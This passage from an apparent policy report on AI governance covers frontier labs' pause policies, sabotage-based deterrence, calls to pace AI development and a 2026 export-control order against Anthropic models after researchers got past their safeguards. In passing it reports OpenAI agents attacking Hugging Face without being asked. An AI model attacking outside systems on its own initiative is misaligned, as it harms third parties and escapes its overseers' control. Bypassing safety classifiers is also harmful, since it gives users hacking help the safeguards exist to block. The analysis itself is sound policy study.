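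In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead would often be hard to achieve, since Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that reproduces parts of his argument.

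Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the new text suggested it would. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and alignment work fell short. It also held back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at spotting misuse. He said no incident had prompted the training delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders have no rule for predicting when Anthropic would slow down again.

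OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and a Critical model also needs them during development. That version required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

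On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* describes a limited release after a pause of a little over two weeks. A small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to give ordinary subscribers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests within days.

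OpenAI's release may have been consistent with its framework, which requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI spent August strengthening its controls, but it also decided whether they were adequate. It treated the Critical finding as a reason to restrict who could use certain abilities, which suits people who want defenders to have those abilities first. The release would have disappointed anyone who had read "halt further development" as a promise to slow down for longer.

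Both companies' texts made restraint depend on what their rivals did. That is reasonable if a careful company would only lose ground to a careless one. It also makes the rule weakest when two companies are closely matched, which is when the slowdown camp thinks a rule is most needed.

### When one state may sabotage another's project

The deterrence camp's threshold applies to governments. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This threshold depends on rivals' beliefs, which a government cannot look up the way a company can look up a legal FLOP limit.

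*Superintelligence Strategy* offers an escalation ladder, a list of hostile acts in order of severity. A state might begin by spying, then steal model weights or quietly damage training runs. Later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities. The ladder does not specify how far a rival's AI must have advanced to justify each step. Hendrycks and his co-authors list defining escalation thresholds among the field's "wicked problems", open-ended problems with no clear test of success.

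David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind MIRI's draft treaty, argued in 2025 that deterrence would need clearer and earlier red lines. One candidate is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. But companies are approaching that point gradually. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own systems, and Amodei says that today's AI still cannot build its successor alone. Chinese officials would have to decide whether to act at 80% or wait until 95%, and whether to believe the reported figure.

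Some vagueness about the threshold may help, because a state that knew exactly where it was could go right up to it. Nuclear powers have often left their red lines unclear for that reason. But an attack on a data centre is much easier to order than a nuclear strike, so governments might act on weaker evidence. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce guesswork and spare data centres that only run ordinary services.

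Inspectors would still need to know what they were looking for. A government that feared losing control of AI would want to stop a reckless project even if it was far behind, while one that feared domination would want to stop a successful project even if it was safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats both loss of control and domination as threats to survival. Better safety research might reassure the first government but alarm the second, since a controllable superintelligence would be more useful to whoever built it.

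### The request for a brake

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that AI research might soon run largely without people, and that no company or country could realistically slow down alone. By 29 July 1,171 people had signed the letter, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

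OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea as companies. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that week that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The letter asked for the means to slow down but did not say when to use them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* praised this as a way to win signatures from people who did not yet think it was time to act. Signatories' comments show how much the letter left undecided. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow "a deadly race". His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination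 to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Sunstein would call this an incompletely theorized agreement, though more on a general power than on a particular outcome. Gao and Sawyer could work on the same monitoring tools for years, but they would probably disagree the first time a tool showed AI research speeding up, because Gao already wanted to slow the race and Sawyer would need to see a crisis first.

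### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down now, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

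He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first. He wrote that pacing would allow enough time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm it, without ending training. He thought an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not define those levels.

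Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right", but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would reduce misuse, but a model under test can attack other companies before release, as OpenAI's agents had done. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the outside evaluators, but wanted AI's benefits to spread faster and did not want a "handful of entities" to control AI.

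Others refused the proposed slowdown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, questioned Amodei's motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance.

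Beijing's suspicion had some basis in the plan. Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a slowdown delayed American companies by a year or two and Chinese companies kept their current pace, China could reach critical abilities first. The extra time he wants depends on Beijing also slowing down, or on controls that widen the lead.

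In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, raises a more practical objection. He argues that nobody can measure the frontier, so it is unclear what pacing it means, though he prefers "pacing" to "pause". Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives, replied that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and he doubted that evaluators could enforce anything.

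### A speed limit without numbers

Amodei answered part of that criticism on 30 November with an outline for legislation that would let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. He had already supported a power to block releases in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) summarises that earlier plan, which used a compute threshold to decide which models needed outside tests. In November he rejected caps on computing power as the way to control the pace of AI development, and preferred to stop models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposed no values for those thresholds, which would be set by a qualified agency such as the government's AI testing center.

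Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could use a much more capable new model only for safety work, and not to build its successors. He compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to its own models.

If the first generation of models takes 120 days to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, ten generations would take about 240 days. A 14-day pause in work after each generation would raise the total to about 380 days, and a 90-day pause would raise it to more than three years. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during the pauses. A fixed pause matters most when generations become very short, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous. Somebody would still have to decide which models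 were capable enough to be covered.

Amodei's outline drew objections from opposite sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligence, said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also quotes Amodei calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further, but thought that Anthropic's standards were still woefully inadequate and that the company was racing toward superintelligence while trying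 to improve everyone's conduct.

Amodei and Casar could both support the same testing agency. If the agency reported that a model was close to improving itself without human help, Amodei would want a delay and better safeguards, while Casar would want nobody to build the next model. Congress has not given any agency the power to act on such a report, so this disagreement has not yet split them. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export-control law.

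Without an agreed pace, nobody can show that a company has exceeded it. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, although Hassabis supported a slower pace in September.

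## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department had published no threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic was a prominent supporter of both export controls and government testing, so at first sight the episode looks like the kind of conflict the thesis predicts.

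### What Anthropic had asked for in May

Anthropic published *2028* (2026), its advice on competing with China, in the week of 14 May, when Trump was holding a summit there. The company argued that the United States and its allies should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months. A Commerce Department analysis had put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

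Anthropic first wanted the government to close gaps in its chip controls, such as smuggling, rented computing power abroad and sales of chipmaking equipment. It cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so Chinese companies would struggle to replace what they lost.

Anthropic's second request concerned distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. It accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It wanted lawmakers to make clear that the practice is illegal, and it called this part of its advice "restrict model access."

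Third, it wanted Washington to promote American AI abroad so that other countries would not come to depend on Chinese systems. Anthropic also wanted an American lead for safety reasons. It argued that companies in a close race would feel pressure to skip precautions, and that talks with China about safety would go best if America was far ahead.

### From release to shutdown

In April, Anthropic had given selected partners an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It considered the model too disruptive for wider release at the time. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) notes that a public version followed less than three months later.

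That version was Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Mythos 5, released the same day to trusted partners only, is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error. Before the release, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

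In an essay on 10 June, Amodei backed a government power to block releases and also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Axios judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

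The two sides disagree about what happened next. In David Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks thought the method gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

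The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic shut down both models that evening and apologised to its customers for what it called a misunderstanding.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

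Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it needs a licence, without first consulting the public on a rule. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the Anthropic order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

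The letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

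Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A company that handed its model weights to a foreign engineer would fit the definition fairly well. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

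Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the department might reply by equating access with release, because a user who asks enough questions can copy some of a model's abilities, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because, under the existing rules, giving a foreign national in America the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Still, the government could have quoted Anthropic's warnings about Chinese distillation to support its case.

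Under another theory, the controlled technology is the model's answers, since some of them might contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

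### Who objected, and to what

People who worry about AI safety had reason to want the government to have the power to block a model, but also to object to how Lutnick used it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observed that many safety advocates had long wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, but called the order the worst version of a licensing system because the decision was arbitrary and came after the model was already on sale. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, another Transformer writer, who had supported earlier attempts at oversight, argued that the shutdown had not achieved safety. According to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), Dean Ball speculated that some people who fear extinction might welcome the delay anyway.

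Ball, who prefers to spread American technology, was scornful. He wrote that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China but would not let the British use America's best models. Yann LeCun, an advocate of open models, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also thought Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but saw the order as a serious escalation in government control over computing.

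China hawks were harder to classify. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, but as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. At a House hearing in July, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga asked why the bureau had not acted on an October 2025 letter about other risks, including chipmaking equipment. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Someone who mainly wanted to obstruct China could reasonably have asked why the bureau was pursuing an American company instead.

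On 26 June, Anthropic's rival OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and called this a "short-term step". CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, says OpenAI had also asked for an export-control strategy that "exports democratic AI", which is close to the third part of Anthropic's May advice.

The strongest reaction abroad was fear of dependence. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security remarks that Washington then made Anthropic disable a system on which allied governments depended. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". *The AI Kill Switch,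 And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) drew the same lesson for India.

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading the order as a deliberate attack on Europe. He is probably right, since American users lost the models too. But a government deciding whether to run its hospitals or power grid on American AI would care more about whether a cut-off could happen again than about what caused the first one.

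### What ended the order

The order ended in two stages. In the first, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable, the model with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and a promise by Anthropic to work with the government on standards for releases.

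On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often, and some users complained that the returned model was worse.

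Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing office, tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick issued the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also reports that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code as Fable. The government has not published a competing analysis. If Anthropic's results are correct, cutting off Fable only denied foreign hackers what they could get elsewhere.

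Anthropic no longer needed a licence, but it made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell them about serious ways round those safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a common, voluntary testing standard for the industry.

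It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. The scale would rate each method by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first two.

The lasting limits on release were small. When Anthropic upgraded both models in September, it made Fable 5.1 available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had restricted Mythos in a similar way before the order. The order did more to change what other companies could expect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the July hearing that companies now knew the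 bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing programme.

### A different end, or a dispute over process

On one reading, the government used export controls, a kind of measure Anthropic supported, for another purpose. Anthropic wanted controls that held China back while its own products spread among allies, but the order cut off Britain as well as China. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until America's national security agencies had strengthened their defences. This suggests the government wanted time to prepare, which would have been a reason to restrict even a well-protected model.

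Another possible purpose was to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow their use in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Anthropic was challenging in court. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the only danger.

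On the other reading, both sides wanted Fable on sale with its hacking abilities blocked, but disagreed about how serious the weakness was and who should judge it. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote while the order was in force that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible". The way the order ended also supports this reading, since officials who wanted to punish the company, or to keep the model for American agencies, would have had little reason to accept a better classifier and allow the model's release.

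Better procedure might also have prevented much of the quarrel. Kessler said the decision rested on the department's own assessment of the risks, but he confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it. A State Department review might have brought up the effect on allies, and an agreed severity scale would have given both sides a basis for their arguments. But Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation meant more national security, while Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

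The second reading fits the evidence better, although the feud probably made the order broader and the talks harder. The settlement leaves some doubt, because Anthropic gave the government promises as well as a new classifier, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. The order might have been partly a way to extract those promises, but even then, Anthropic already favoured early access for government testers.

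The dispute was not a fracture by the test used for the other coalitions. It arose when officials applied a measure, but nobody has shown that incompatible purposes caused it. The measure also differed from the one Anthropic had backed, because Anthropic had asked in its May paper for controls on China and the letter covered the whole world. The older alliance survived the dispute. Anthropic expanded its work with the government's testers, and Amodei was still asking for tighter controls on chips in September.

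A more serious weakness in Fable's safeguards could divide Anthropic and the government. Anthropic thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. If no classifier could block it, officials might restrict the model to American agencies and companies, as they briefly did with Mythos in late June. Anthropic would then have to choose between protecting a lead over China and supplying the allies it wants to keep as customers.

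## Is it wise to postpone the disagreement about ends?

Anthropic and the Trump administration still work together on testing, although they disagree about whether rules for AI should be binding. Since 2021, several writers have recommended that groups with different ends deliberately cooperate in this way, adopting useful measures now and arguing later about what the measures are for.

### An agreement designed for allies

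In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that people working on AI policy borrow Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements. They worried about a split between researchers who study harms AI already causes, such as algorithmic bias, and researchers who study dangers from far more capable systems. If the two groups quarrelled in public, officials might treat them as rival lobbies instead of a community of experts.

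Stix and Maas drew lessons from earlier technologies, suggesting that nanotechnology researchers may have lost political influence after a public dispute in 2003 caricatured their field. In their account, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s did better. These scientists kept to concrete goals they agreed on, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped make possible the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

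Stix and Maas set two conditions for putting a disagreement aside. It must look intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there is too little time to try. The groups that disagree must also share practical problems that need urgent action. For example, someone who fears that AI propaganda will distort the next election and someone who fears that a future regime will use AI to make its values permanent can both support limits on manipulation.

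They expected such agreements to reduce public confusion and give policymakers one integrated set of proposals. Rules written for specific problems would also stay useful longer, because they would not depend on forecasts of AI progress. Regulators in different fields, such as health care and the military, could learn from each other's versions of the same problem.

Some proponents of postponing the disagreement concede three weaknesses. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute may break suddenly, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It is also a stopgap, and adopting it too early may cut off a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. And if the groups agree only on a vague principle, they get no concrete policy and lose the chance to argue about the principle itself.

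Stix and Maas were writing about two groups of near-allies. Both groups wanted AI to benefit society, and Stix and Maas thought the differences between them were exaggerated. A plan to build superintelligence first and a treaty to prevent it are much further apart, so the argument only partly supports that wider alliance. The dispute between the race and halt camps also meets the first condition mainly because time is short. Much of it is about whether people could control a superintelligence, which research might eventually settle.

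### Building capacity before deciding how to use it

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for an end that rival camps could share, rather than shared measures. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop it. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, explained the choice in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Human agency, he said, "is the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value", so people have a reason to protect it whatever else they want.

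In introducing a Chinese version of the paper for a centre at Fudan University, Yuan (2026) highlighted its claim that Washington and Beijing, though rivals, both want to keep the ability to decide their own futures. This gives both governments a reason to avoid building an AI that nobody controls. But each cares most about its own self-determination, and American officials could conclude that only an American superintelligence would protect theirs. Beijing would see such a superintelligence as the outcome it wanted to avoid. The shared end is therefore too abstract to settle the dispute between the race and slowdown camps.

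In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Governments would collect reports from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, test models, set security standards and hire experts. The proposal is radical in its spending, with almost no limit on money for anything that improves the odds of a good outcome even slightly.

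They think this preparation would help people with opposed expectations. If Aschenbrenner is right that Washington will take over AI development in a hurry, officials with good information will do it less badly. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, who wants to keep development open and decentralised by favouring defensive technologies, would also benefit, because a government with other options is less likely to seize control in a panic. An earlier version of the essay ended by saying that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how to use the capacity but "should agree on building it".

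In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND likewise propose neither a race nor a slowdown. They want Washington to focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many long-term options open as it can.

After the employees' open letter of July 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, offered a longer list of proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were unsure whether slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so they looked for steps worth taking either way. Each step had to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI. It had to be cheap or useful even if the danger never arrived. It also had to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating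 an apparatus that someone would probably misuse.

Their proposals for verifying agreements fit these criteria well. They say that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on ways to check how a rival is using its chips. They propose a contest in which teams run small computing clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching a cheat. The contest would cost little, and neither government would have to promise anything.

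### Low-regret measures on which the lists disagree

A measure can help under one plan and do harm under another. Chip export controls, for example, help if the aim is to win a race but do harm if the aim is to verify a treaty. People cannot sensibly adopt such a measure before choosing a plan. The table compares three lists said to avoid this problem.

| Measure | Winter and Bullock | Fist and colleagues | Marsh |
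|---|---|---|---|
| Government hiring and expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a small risk of harm |
| Information from companies | Yes, by law | Yes, partly by law | Yes, through a committee of Congress |
| Chip registry | Not proposed | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Stricter chip export controls | Not proposed | Yes | Uncertain |

Fist and colleagues count export controls as low-regret because they expect a longer American lead to allow more time for safety work and give Washington more leverage in talks. They estimate that American companies have about ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones and are about eight months ahead. Tighter controls could raise the computing advantage to more than a hundredfold and, with other measures, extend the lead to more than two years. Marsh thinks the same leverage could lead Washington to conclude that it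 doesn't need a deal.

The best reply to this objection is to shorten the list. All three lists include government expertise and better information, which help an official carry out almost any plan. Even these are not completely neutral, since a test may reveal a dangerous ability that the armed forces want to use. But the company that built the model can usually find that ability itself and offer it to them, so government testing adds little risk. Export controls and weight protection belong in a separate group, which supporters should adopt only with an agreed plan or with safeguards for the other side.

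### Who will use the capacity

Supporters of a measure do not choose who will be in office when it is used. Bullock (2026) concedes that a government given the capacity to regulate may seem likely to find needless uses for it. He cannot promise that nobody will abuse the new powers, or that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to use them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) supports transparency and government expertise, but warns that capacity "can be used for bad ends" and that officials able to monitor AI closely could violate people's rights.

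The political commentator Anton Leicht gave safety advocates a related warning before the 2026 midterm elections. Some advocates hoped that populist Republicans would displace the "tech right", the technology investors and executives close to Trump, because some populists had backed safety bills. Leicht replied that lawmakers can easily propose bills that will never pass, and that the same lawmakers might act differently once in power. He thought it risky to give allies power because of commitments that were incidental to their main aims.

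Winter and Bullock reply by choosing measures that help a government protect its citizens but do little to help it threaten them. For this reason they left out broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, in which officials seemed to be abusing the kind of powers a government might want in a real emergency. They also suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

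Another reply is that a government without suitable tools will use unsuitable ones. The June order against Anthropic's models relied on a law Congress wrote for exports, and the government issued it even though no testing agency had clear powers. Government testers then helped end it. This is a good argument for expertise and agreed procedures, but a weaker one for a power such as disabling chips remotely, which could do great harm if the wrong person controlled it.

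### A later argument at higher stakes

Postponing the disagreement may move it to a worse time. A deal with China struck late in a race would be harder to verify, as Marsh warns, and the two governments would know less about each other and have more to lose. RAND's crisis exercise, in which participants split according to what they feared most, suggests that people would still disagree about ends in an emergency.

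Waiting also favours some camps over others. While people postpone the argument, companies keep building more capable models, which the race camp wants and the halt camp opposes. The halt camp would have to accept its opponents' policy to follow the first half of Winter and Bullock's advice, which is to avoid heavy regulation for now. If superintelligence is only a few years away, it may arrive before people return to the argument.

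Winter and Bullock answer that a treaty banning frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one lose little by supporting preparation while they keep campaigning. They add that hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so governments that wait until the danger is plain will have to act without either. This argument is persuasive as long as the campaigning continues, but it fails if lawmakers treat a reporting law as proof that they have dealt with the problem, or if campaign groups soften their public demands to keep their allies.

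Delay can also help, because people may find it easier to agree on fair rules for controlling a measure before they know who will control it. An alliance can therefore postpone the choice of ends more safely than the question of who decides.

### The bootlegger charge

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, borrowed Yandle's terms in a June 2023 essay. The Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded their companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought the biggest banks had after the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warns more generally that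 controls on the bottlenecks of AI development could concentrate the industry and invite regulatory capture.

Members of an alliance can more easily hide a commercial interest if the alliance never discusses its purposes. The scrubber mandate also showed that when an agency writes the rule, the commercial partner may get its way on the most important detail.

But the charge applies to both sides. Leicht describes Leading the Future, a $100 million election fund that Andreessen's firm helped finance, as the tech right's main weapon against its opponents. He also thinks Nvidia's importance to the American economy gives it influence in the Oval Office, whoever runs technology policy. If a profit motive discredited an argument, it would discredit the case against regulation too.

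It is more useful to ask whom a measure burdens. Winter and Bullock say that under the reporting rule Biden's Commerce Department proposed, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. Such a rule doesn't protect large companies from start-ups, but a licence for large training runs might, because established companies can more easily afford the lawyers. Fist and colleagues propose protection from competition law for companies that share information about Chinese copying of their models, and government contracts that could subsidise computing power for safety teams. Both ideas may be sound, but they directly benefit large companies, so the bootlegger charge deserves a closer look there than for a reporting rule.

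### When two opposed camps both say yes

A simple example, with numbers invented for this report, shows why rival camps might support the same chip registry. Let *p* be the chance that the slowdown camp will control it. That camp gains 10 if it controls the registry and loses 4 if the race camp does. Its expected gain is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 4, so it supports the registry if *p* is above 4/14, about 0.29.

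The race camp gains 6 if it controls the registry and loses 8 if its rival does. Its expected gain is 6(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 6 − 14*p*, so it supports the registry if *p* is below 6/14, about 0.43. If the two camps share one estimate of *p*, they can agree only when it falls between their thresholds. If their estimates differ, they can also agree when each expects to be in charge.

| Beliefs about *p* | Slowdown camp expects | Race camp expects | Result |
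|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.35 | +0.9 | +1.1 | Both support |
| Both say 0.50 | +3.0 | −1.0 | Race camp opposes |
| Slowdown camp says 0.70, race camp says 0.20 | +5.8 | +3.2 | Both support strongly |

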